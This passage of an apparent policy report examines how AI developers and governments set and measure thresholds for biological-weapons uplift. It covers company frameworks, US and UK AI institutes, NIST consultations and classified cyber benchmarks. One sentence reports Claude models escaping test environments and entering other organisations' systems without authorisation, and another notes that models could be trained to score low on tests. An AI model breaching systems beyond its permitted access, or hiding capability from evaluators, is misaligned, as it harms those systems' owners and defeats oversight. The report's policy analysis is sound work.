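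At both of Google's levels, an internal body must accept the remaining risk before an external release. The critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. Google added the lower level in April 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the two levels separately.

These choices affect one another. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it can consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, because Google's model would then add less risk. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that a careful company that pauses may let less careful ones set the pace of development. Each position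 is understandable for a single company, but together they mean that one developer with a loose threshold can weaken the case for everyone else's safeguards, which is the main practical reason to want a common threshold.

### How much agreement there is on "non-expert uplift"

The industry's own account is fairly optimistic. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares six member companies' frameworks as of May 2025 and finds an "emerging consensus" on one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

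The Forum says a company can define a threshold by a capability, the computing power used in training, a harmful outcome, or a level of risk. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. People care about the risk itself, but it is very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds have become the most common compromise. The Forum mainly wants companies to use the shared threshold to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. It does not treat the threshold as proof that an attack has become feasible, because a novice would still need a laboratory and materials.

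All six companies worry about people who could not cause a biological disaster without help, and all want to measure what AI adds. This agreement excludes some other approaches, such as acting whenever a model answers a hazardous question.

However, the Forum acknowledges that companies describe the necessary uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without an agreed meaning for those words. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's "High" level could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic itself has used more than one figure. Besides the fivefold ratio in its trial for Claude Opus 4, it set a signal of 2 for a series of trials in which Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The trials were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and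 2 means very little.

The baseline is unsettled too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of novices succeed at a harmless task with a new model, and that 6% would have succeeded with the tools of 2021, 8% with the AI models of 2023 and 12% with the models already on the market. The new model's uplift ratio is then 2.5, about 1.9 or 1.25, depending on the baseline. If "significant" meant a doubling, a company using the 2021 baseline would have to act and companies using the other two would not, even though all three had run the same trial and got the same result.

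The Frontier Model Forum recognizes that a fixed baseline year guards against the "boiling frog" problem but may become less relevant as the world changes. A fixed year also becomes hard to test against, because researchers in late 2026 cannot give participants the internet of 2021.

Even the definition of "non-expert" varies. OpenAI and Anthropic define it by training, and Google defines it by resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes Google's wording to imply a similar level of expertise, but that reading is generous, because a trained biologist with no money has few resources and a lot of skill. The companies may share a concern about novices, but they rank it differently. Microsoft's framework, as the Forum quotes it, puts help for low-skilled people with known threats at its highest level, "Critical", while OpenAI puts much the same thing at "High", the lower of its two levels.

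### Similar words and different tests

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that the companies' lower thresholds agree only in wording. Their upper thresholds do not agree even in wording, since Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level or Anthropic's level for novel weapons.

The difference is clearest in what each company must show. OpenAI sets indicative scores on particular tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and relies on analysis and argument. Google uses "early warning" evaluations built around predefined scenarios, with alert levels meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level.

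Google's critical level also refers to expected harm, which depends on more than uplift. A model that helped novices a great deal might meet OpenAI's "High" definition but not Google's if Google judged that very few people would attempt an attack.

In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" as a precaution, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 above its lower threshold, and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level. Gemini may have been less useful to a novice, Google's threshold may have been higher, or Google may have required firmer evidence before acting. An outsider could not tell which from the decisions alone.

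Threshold definitions do not settle how much evidence a company requires before it acts. Two companies with identical definitions and scores could act differently if only one waited for proof. OpenAI extended its precautionary approach from biology to cybersecurity in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities.

Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ. SB 53, a California law on AI safety, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, not in any statutory sense, and its upper threshold refers to consequences on the scale of COVID-19. A test designed around the larger event could miss models capable of contributing to the smaller one.

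*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes replacing this with a common minimum and a shared way to measure it, while leaving each company free to be stricter. The minimum would be based on uplift at the hardest stages of an attack, where help would matter most. But the paper could not put its proposal into effect. A shared test would have to be hard enough to separate current models, accepted outside the company that made it, and broad enough to cover the whole route to harm. No biological test meets all three requirements. The Virology Capabilities Test comes close to meeting the first two but covers only part of the route. Anthropic's trials with expert participants cover much more, but other researchers cannot repeat them.

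### Triggers for action

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, thinks what is missing is an advance agreement on what counts as a warning. In 2023 he had to judge whether a small cluster of infections abroad might be the start of a pandemic. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would count as a warning. They checked the data, found no such spread, and did not alert the president. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that agreeing on the trigger beforehand kept them from dismissing a real emergency or declaring a false one.

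He wants the same discipline for AI and biology. A voluntary accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed in October 2026 asks for monitoring and independent assessments, but in Panjabi's view it still leaves the companies largely to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposes three triggers and pairs each with a response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators red-team models before release |
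| A worrying AI-generated genetic sequence reaches a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and laboratories that accept remote work |

Unlike the companies' thresholds, most of these refer to events in the world. A government could notice a suspicious order without a validated benchmark. People other than AI developers are responsible for several of the responses, which makes sense if the remaining obstacles are physical.

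But the proposal still has the measurement problem. "Substantially" is as vague as "significant", and proving that AI has reduced the need for experience would probably take a trial like Active Site's. Some of the responses would also come too late if people waited for the trigger. Without tracing tools, for instance, investigators might never learn that a sequence came from an AI model. Panjabi's triggers are more useful for deciding what must be in place beforehand than for deciding when to start.

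Panjabi's influenza example was also easier because epidemiologists have seen sustained spread many times and know what it looks like. He could therefore set a trigger already known to work, which no one can do yet for AI-enabled attacks.

### The case for waiting

If nobody knows where the threshold should be, there is a good argument against agreeing on a common one now. A test that several companies have adopted is harder to replace than one company's own, because they all have to agree again. If they had settled on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, with OpenAI's indicative score of 31% as the threshold, every leading model would now be well above it. The threshold would no longer distinguish between them, and developers would have had less reason to build better tests.

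If every company uses the same test, they will also all miss the dangers it doesn't detect. With different tests, a danger that one company misses might show up in another's results. A fixed test is also easier to game. *STREAM* mentions Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. Even without fraud, a developer facing a well-known biological threshold might train a model in ways that lower its score on that test but leave it about as useful to an attacker.

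Anthropic's recent experience illustrates the problem with fixing a threshold's wording early. Until May 2026, its upper threshold referred to models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to produce weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In April the company admitted that many existing models already met this description if it was read literally, but it thought the wording was a poor match for the risk it had in mind. A month later it adopted the current version, about replacing scarce specialists, to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

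The new definition is more precise, and a group of competing companies or a legislature would probably have taken much longer to adopt it. But the episode shows why people want thresholds that a company cannot change alone. Anthropic rewrote the threshold when its models had arguably crossed it, and outsiders have to take the company's word that it did so because the old wording was wrong, not because the consequences were inconvenient.

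Companies can avoid part of this dilemma by standardising what they disclose before they agree on what to test. Medicine has long worked this way. CONSORT, a widely used checklist, covers what researchers should report about a clinical trial, but not which treatment they should study. If all developers disclosed their baselines, scoring rules and elicitation methods, outsiders could compare rival tests and see which were worth adopting. A bad reporting rule is also easier to fix than a bad testing rule. *STREAM* calls itself "version 1" for this reason, and the transparency guidelines that many scientific journals use were adopted and revised between 2015 and 2025.

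This reply is persuasive for benchmarks but less so for human trials, where a team cannot fix the wrong choice of comparison group by describing the group clearly. Such trials are rare and expensive, so some early agreement on participants and baselines would be worth having even if it turned out slightly wrong. Without it, the next few trials may be as hard to compare as recent ones have been.

Better reporting also cannot postpone the decision about thresholds. A company about to release a model has to choose safeguards, and it will use some threshold whether or not anyone else has agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of a strong safety argument may be very different from another's. It would prefer that third parties judge whether the arguments are adequate and that countries harmonise the standards of evidence they apply.

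## The national institute as convener

A developer can't set a common standard for its competitors, who have little reason to trust one it wrote. National institutes are better placed to bring the parties together. They mostly do this as conveners, helping developers, researchers and officials agree on a method that the institutes have no power to impose.

### How convening works

A convener might settle small questions such as how to score refusals. Whether GPT-6 Astra passes OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test depends on the scoring rule.

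An institute that wanted a common rule for refusals might begin by publicly asking developers and outside testers how they treat them, and why. A working group could then narrow the replies to a couple of options. With a developer's agreement, the institute could give the same questions to a version of the model without safeguards, to see which rule produces scores closest to the model's real ability. If another country's institute got similar results, the first could publish the rule as draft guidance, invite comments and revise it. Nobody would have to follow the final version, but a developer that used a different rule would probably have to explain why.

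The US centre has taken each of these steps, on broader questions than this one. Its consortium divided some of its work among task forces, including Task Force 4.2, which dealt with general-purpose models that might help someone develop or use a chemical or biological weapon. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the task force was the only group trying to bring together the people who build chatbots and the people who build specialised biological models. But hardly any developers of biological models had joined.

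The centre has also had to convene the rest of the government, because the government's AI experts are rarely its weapons experts. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) so that US agencies could work together on research and testing.

Testing agreements let an institute produce its own results and compare them with the developers'. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after their release.

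The institute develops guidance through rounds of drafting and comment. In 2024 it published draft 800-1, on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent comments that September, and later commended the guidance for recognising that models used together can create risks. NIST's newer drafts cover narrower questions about the methods used in benchmarks and uplift studies. These may be easier to agree on, because a company can accept a rule about comparison groups without conceding anything about how dangerous its model is.

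### The 2024 request on chemical and biological models

On 4 October 2024, the US institute, NIST, issued a request for information titled *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*. It is the fullest public record of a government asking for help with these measurements. The request appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, at volume 89, page 80886, and anyone could reply within 60 days.

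The request covered models that help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Examples include protein design tools and automated platforms for running experiments. NIST asked 23 questions under five headings: how to assess these models, how to reduce the risk of misuse, what happens when several models work together, how the models affect existing defences, and what should happen next.

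Several of the questions were about measurement. NIST asked whether the benchmarks and red-teaming methods that testers use on chatbots could be adapted, and what their weaknesses would be. It also asked whether one method could work across different types of model or whether each type would need its own. In the last two questions, NIST asked the people it hoped to convene about the role of national institutes, including how they might create and spread best practices and "norms".

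NIST planned to post all relevant replies online without redactions, and it told people to leave out anything confidential. This made the process open, but companies could not use it to share unpublished tests or worrying results in confidence.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent a 32-page response that dealt only with biological models. The institute's definition covered models that produce "novel" designs, and the Center wanted to drop that word because it is hard to say when a model's output is truly new. But it also thought the definition included many models that could never cause large-scale harm. It proposed concentrating on models that met any of three conditions: the developer claimed a worrying capability for them, they had been trained on highly sensitive biological data, or they had been trained with more than 10²³ computing operations.

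The last condition is the easiest to check, but the Center did not want to rely on it alone. The most dangerous biological models might be small ones with an unusual ability, whereas concern about chatbots usually focuses on the largest and newest. The Center also expected that the computing threshold would need regular revision as developers learned to do more with less.

The Center mainly asked for a standard set of ready-made tests, which the government or another outside body could provide. Developers would not each have to design their own, they would all face the same standard, and one body could keep the tests up to date. The Center suggested Inspect, the British institute's software for running evaluations, as a possible template. It also asked for ways to check whether protective measures work, and for tools that can detect sensitive data in a model's training set.

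Much of the answer concerned the people who would have to use these tests. A few big companies make the leading chatbots, but hundreds and perhaps thousands of biological models are publicly available, many from university groups with little money. Their developers may know little about biosecurity, and they gain nothing from learning that their model is dangerous. The Center therefore recommended a coordinating body for these developers, research grants that set aside money for testing, and guidance on choosing an outside evaluator. It also suggested that scientific publishers ask for a section on safety. These ideas are sensible because they tie testing to things researchers already want, such as funding and publication.

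The Center was cautious about using some common chatbot testing methods on biological models. It generally advised against red-teaming that tries to elicit dangerous designs, because a successful test could itself create a hazard, and preferred tests on harmless stand-ins. It also saw little use for uplift trials of biological models by themselves, since the main worry is that these models could make new things possible, and it is unclear what the comparison group would be. It did want testers to measure how much chatbots help people use biological models.

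Finally, the Center asked for a permanent forum where government, companies and outside experts could share sensitive information, with some company staff holding security clearances. It based this partly on a 51-person meeting it held in November 2023. Industry participants said they were ready to work with governments on biological risk, but needed to know which risks to prioritize and how to tell whether their models posed them. This is some evidence that companies wanted more direction than they were getting, but their statements at a meeting don't reliably predict what they would accept if a test delayed a product.

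The request's effect is hard to judge. NIST had promised only that the responses "may inform" its approach to biosecurity evaluations. The deadline fell less than seven weeks before President Trump took office, and by the following June the institute had been renamed. A second draft of the 800-1 guidance came out in January 2025 with more material on chemical and biological risks, but it is unclear how much the responses shaped it. The later drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies give advice on method, not the ready-made set of tests for biological models that the Center had in mind.

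Asking for evidence is the easiest part of convening. Someone then has to choose between the answers, and some respondents will dislike the choice.

### Joint tests and the British approach

Two institutes that run a test together have to make some of those choices. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, done before Anthropic released it. They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and how well its safeguards held. They compared it with its previous version and two OpenAI models.

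That model is now two years old, so its scores are of very little use for judging current ones. The test is still a useful precedent because two governments examined the same commercial model before its release and published their findings. This is rare, since Reuel and colleagues found that published benchmark scores almost always come from a single party. But the institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources, and they might have found more with a longer test.

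The British institute has kept to the advisory role that ministers gave it in 2023. It tests models, shares its findings with their developers, and publishes research and tools that others can use. Its December 2025 report on trends found that leading models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge.

Publishing trends suits a body that does not judge products. Ministers can learn how quickly models are improving, and companies have less reason to fear that cooperation will embarrass them. But a trend does not show what to do about a particular model, so a developer that is unsure whether its next release crosses a threshold still has to decide for itself.

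### The case for government leadership

The first reason to put a government body in charge of this work is that there is no common standard, and no developer has the authority to choose one for the others. An industry body could do some of the work, and the Frontier Model Forum has started on terms and thresholds, but a strict test might delay its own members' products.

Another premise is that some tests depend on secret knowledge. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that developers understand their own models best, while governments and outside specialists know more about biological threats. A company that designs a test without that knowledge may test for the wrong dangers, and it can't ask for classified details in an open consultation.

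Governments also answer to the public, which would bear most of the harm from a biological catastrophe. If an institute sets too lenient a test, voters and legislators can at least demand an explanation, whereas they have much less power over a company's safety team.

A public body can also save money by paying for a benchmark once and letting everyone use it. A good benchmark costs a lot to develop but little to reuse, so it makes little sense for each developer to pay for its own, and a small university group may be unable to afford one.

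Not all of these premises require the convener to be a government. The lack of a standard shows only that someone should bring people together to agree on one, and scientists sometimes do this without a government. When NIST published its request, more than 100 people had already signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design. They had not settled how to put the commitments into practice, and the Center thought official guidance could help with that. A charity could also pay for shared benchmarks.

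The best reason for a government to be the convener is that only a government can decide who may see secret information. Accountability is a good reason only if the institute publishes enough for the public to judge its work. An institute that tests models privately and reports the results only to the developer and the president may be useful to both, but it is little more accountable to voters than a company would be.

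### The objections

The most obvious objection is that a convener can't make anyone comply. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts AI with cars. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. An AI institute can only offer a method and hope that companies adopt it, and the developer with the loosest threshold has the least reason to do so.

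An institute's lack of legal powers has some advantages, however. Companies may speak more openly to a body that can't fine them, and the institute can change its advice quickly when a test turns out to be poor. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the methods voluntary until they are better, because nobody has validated a biological threshold the way car regulators can check their crash-test dummies against thousands of real crashes. That argument would be more convincing if anyone had said when they expect the methods to be good enough.

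The second problem is access. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can decide how early to hand over a model, how long the testers have, and whether they get a version without safeguards, and it can end the agreement. An institute that depends on the developer for access has a reason to go easy on it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the institute has been too lenient. With specialised models, drug and biotechnology companies may also worry that outside testing would expose their intellectual property.

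In return, an institute can offer to run tests that a company lacks the knowledge to run, and the public may trust its findings more than the company's own. How much bargaining power this gives the institute probably depends on how good its staff are, which makes the next objection more serious.

Governments find it hard to hire and keep AI specialists, and the US centre is very small. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Based on SecureBio's estimate of what a large laboratory trial costs, a few trials would use up the centre's whole budget, leaving nothing for cybersecurity or its other work. The centre can afford to write guidance and run benchmarks, but these don't fill the largest gaps in the evidence on biological risk.

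An institute is also part of a government, and governments have political aims. Ministers might want a favourable report on a domestic company, a harsh one on a foreign rival, or no report at all. Scientific bodies inside governments have long faced this pressure, but it is especially awkward for a convener, because the parties have to believe that the convener has no stake in the answer.

A last difficulty is specific to biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that if the US government tried to elicit dangerous designs from biological AI models, even for defensive reasons, other countries might mistake this for work on weapons. A university or non-profit would raise less suspicion. The risk of such a mistake is another reason for governments to use harmless stand-ins, and to disclose a test's purpose when they can't disclose its contents.

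### The US centre in late 2026

Several of these objections now apply fairly well to the US centre. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. As of early November, the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, according to ABC News. Other staff had left too.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report from June that the administration had ordered the centre to stop. In August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests at least one large developer saw some value in it.

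In May, DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to unreleased models. Officials may therefore know more about the leading models than they did in 2024, but they are telling the public less.

The most sensitive change is who the centre answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics fear the White House could alter or play down findings, including those about biological weapons, to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

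A centre with the president's attention might find it easier to get companies to cooperate, but it might also become less willing to publish results that embarrass them. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry, as described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

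The administration hasn't been open about the rest of its testing either. It declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under freedom of information law. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to withhold the details of a biological test, but they don't obviously apply to the rules for which models the government tests and what it does with the results.

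Public work on methods has continued. NIST published its draft guide to uplift studies on 24 November, more than two weeks after the Associated Press story appeared. So the US government is still asking researchers how to measure uplift, even though the centre no longer publishes reports on how particular models perform. For a convener, work on methods matters more than those reports, because every developer and outside tester can use a shared method, while a report on one model soon goes out of date.

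But the two kinds of work are hard to separate for long. Guidance is more persuasive when the body that issues it has visibly used it, and researchers can check a recommended method much more easily if they can see the results it gives. If the centre recommends a way to run uplift studies but keeps its own studies private, other teams will have to find the method's faults for themselves.

### Putting the centre into law

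The executive branch created the US centre and has since changed its name twice. Congress has funded it but has not established it in law, which helps explain why an administration can change its direction so easily.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9363, would put the centre on a legal footing and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0.

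It would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current budget, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). (Authorisation only permits the spending, and a separate law has to provide the money.) Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but put off deciding how much higher.

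The centre would still be a convener. According to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, companies could choose whether to take part in testing, and the centre could not regulate them. The committee added some duties, such as developing standards for AI agents and following progress in AI systems that do AI research. On the same day it approved other bills that would give NIST more convening work. One would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models, and another would set up a voluntary system for reporting flaws, with common definitions.

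A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since people are more likely to join a body they expect to last. But a law would not necessarily make the centre independent. The amendments the House Science Committee considered were about money, staff and research topics. None dealt with who may stop the centre from publishing or where its staff should report, although the Wall Street Journal had reported the halt in publishing about two weeks earlier.

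The bill does not seem to have moved since. In August, Modern Action still listed the committee's vote as the latest action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

In September 2024 the same committee approved a similar bill, but it never became law. House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. Few in either party or at the leading companies openly oppose a national centre, but Congress has not yet considered it urgent enough to pass the legislation.

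Obernolte has also proposed stronger legislation. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of a much broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft included a section on the centre and would have overridden many state laws on AI. On 23 July he introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

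The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers of the most advanced models, and larger companies would have more of them. The duties would include independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This would answer the objection that nobody can compel a developer to take part. But auditors would still need an accepted way to measure biological risk, so compulsory audits would give a convener more work.

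## Open standards and classified tests

A convener needs a method that other scientists can inspect, because few of them will accept one on trust. But a detailed test of biological danger may be unsafe to publish, because questions about the hardest steps of an attack, along with the correct answers, could help someone carry one out. This is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread.

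Test developers also keep questions private because a test loses its value once models have learned the answers. Suppose a model would score 40% on a benchmark it had never seen. If a quarter of the questions leak into its training data and it gets all of those right, it will score 55%. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were 50%, the model's developer would add them only because of the leak.

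Some questions in a biological test may need to be secret only to keep the test fair. Testers can publish these afterwards, as school exam boards release old papers for pupils to practise on. Testers might never release other questions because they contain dangerous information, just as an exam board for bomb-disposal officers might permanently withhold some of its questions.

### What can be open

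Most of what other scientists need in order to judge a test is fairly safe to publish:

| Part of a test | Usual treatment | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and a general threat model | Open | Nobody can compare results without them |
| Design, including participants, baseline and scoring rule | Open | Other teams need it to find faults or repeat the work |
| Overall scores and their uncertainty | Usually open | Scores inform the public, but could also show an attacker which model is most useful |
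| Individual questions and answers | Mostly withheld | They may be hazardous, and models may learn them |
| Detailed findings, such as full records of what a model said | Mostly withheld | They may contain the dangerous help that the test was looking for |

Outsiders can learn a lot from the open parts. For example, Ho and Berg could criticise one benchmark's use of planted errors because its design was public.

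But outsiders can't tell whether the answer key is right, whether the questions are ambiguous, or whether they cover the steps that matter. Somebody independent has to read the questions to check this, as the *STREAM* reporting standard allows.

The US government has tried some arrangements between full publication and full secrecy. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas. Developers cannot train on data they have not seen, and NIST can still explain how the grading works.

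In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it was the company's first benchmark from a partnership with the US centre. Chemistry raises many of the same worries as biology, so the centre evidently does not think every test in a sensitive field must be secret.

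### Executive Order 14409

The administration went much further towards secrecy with tests of hacking ability. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order concerns computer security and never mentions biology, but it shows what happens when a government measures a dangerous capability in secret.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers by the same deadline. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

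Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The director of the NSA decides on the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. The departments must consult NIST, the government's specialist in measurement, about the process as a whole, but the order does not require the NSA director to consult it about the threshold.

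Accounts differ on how voluntary these arrangements are. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, points out that developers can decline to join the framework but cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. But the order does not oblige developers to hand over unreleased models, so the NSA would presumably have to wait for an unwilling developer to release a model before testing it.

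*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, a secret threshold influences companies much more than the text of the order suggests.

The administration met its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a way to test hacking capabilities and notes that it came weeks after AI agents breached several companies' systems.

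Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics were concerned Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". Fortune also reported that officials had reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Those companies can plan their next releases around rules that a smaller competitor may never have read. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress also complained, calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote that it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it.

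### Reasons for secrecy

The order gives no explicit reason for classifying the benchmarks, although its stated aims include hardening computer systems against external threats and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. One plausible reason is that a realistic hacking test might reveal unrepaired software flaws or show foreign governments how much the NSA knows. Another is that developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. Companies also have secrets, and the order makes the government's access to their models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure rules.

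These are good reasons to protect questions, raw results and unreleased models, but they apply less clearly to the threshold. A developer that knew exactly where the threshold was might build a model that scored just below it, but the leading developers already publish their own thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, at least in general terms. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, observed that the order does not explain which factors will decide whether a model is covered, or how much of this the public will learn. It wants the government to balance security against transparency and congressional oversight. The order commits officials only to sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

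### Whether biology has a parallel process

The administration does not appear to have announced a classified benchmarking process for biology like the one for hacking, though one could exist unannounced. The other tasks in Executive Order 14409 are also about computer security and give no hint of one. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service explainer for members of Congress, lists the benchmarking process alongside a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and funding for research on finding software flaws.

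In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work, years after cutting the departments responsible, because of fears that AI could enable biological attacks. The article is about defences and does not establish that the government has a new way to measure what AI models can do. The US centre's biosecurity evaluations remain unclassified, although it no longer publishes reports on particular models.

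The NSA's approach would be riskier in biology because mistakes would be harder to find. A hacking test closely resembles real hacking, since testers can run a model on a practice network and see whether it gets in. They can also compare their results with real incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases by September 2026 in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. If the NSA's benchmark rated such a model as harmless, somebody would probably notice.

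Biological testers have no comparable record, so criticism from other scientists is one of the few ways they can discover that a test is wrong. But the case for withholding questions is also stronger in biology. A software company can repair a flaw, which makes a question about it much less dangerous, whereas nobody can patch the human body. The process for biological tests should therefore probably be at least as strict as the NSA's about individual questions, and much more open about everything else.

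### Independent assessors

The order also gives the NSA director a great deal of power. Mingyan Liu criticizes this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), arguing that the director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The order is a little ambiguous about who decides whether a model meets the standard, but it doesn't name anyone other than the director.

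Combining the two roles makes it easy to move the threshold after seeing a result. When Anthropic rewrote its upper biological threshold in 2026, outsiders could at least compare the old and new wording, but the public would not know if the NSA moved a classified threshold.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. She names four with experience of AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. She does not ask the government to abandon classified testing, and federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's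 programme for authorising cloud computing services.

An extra layer of assessment would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none and early access to a powerful model is valuable.

The proposal would separate the assessors from the AI industry, but not fully from the government. The centres work closely with the agencies that the order puts in charge of benchmarking, and an organisation that relies on the Defense Department for its income may hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is poor. The comparison with FedRAMP is imperfect because its security requirements are public. A cloud company can dispute an assessor's interpretation of them, which an AI developer could not easily do if the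 benchmark and threshold were classified.

Even so, a second team that can see the questions and record its objections would be clearly better than none. The same approach could work for biology, although the government would need centres with different expertise. Los Alamos National Laboratory is one possibility. It is a federally funded centre with biologists and secure facilities, and it ran the small uplift pilot in 2025.

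### The White House Accord

Biology does appear in another of the administration's agreements, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Trump published the accord on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed it. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

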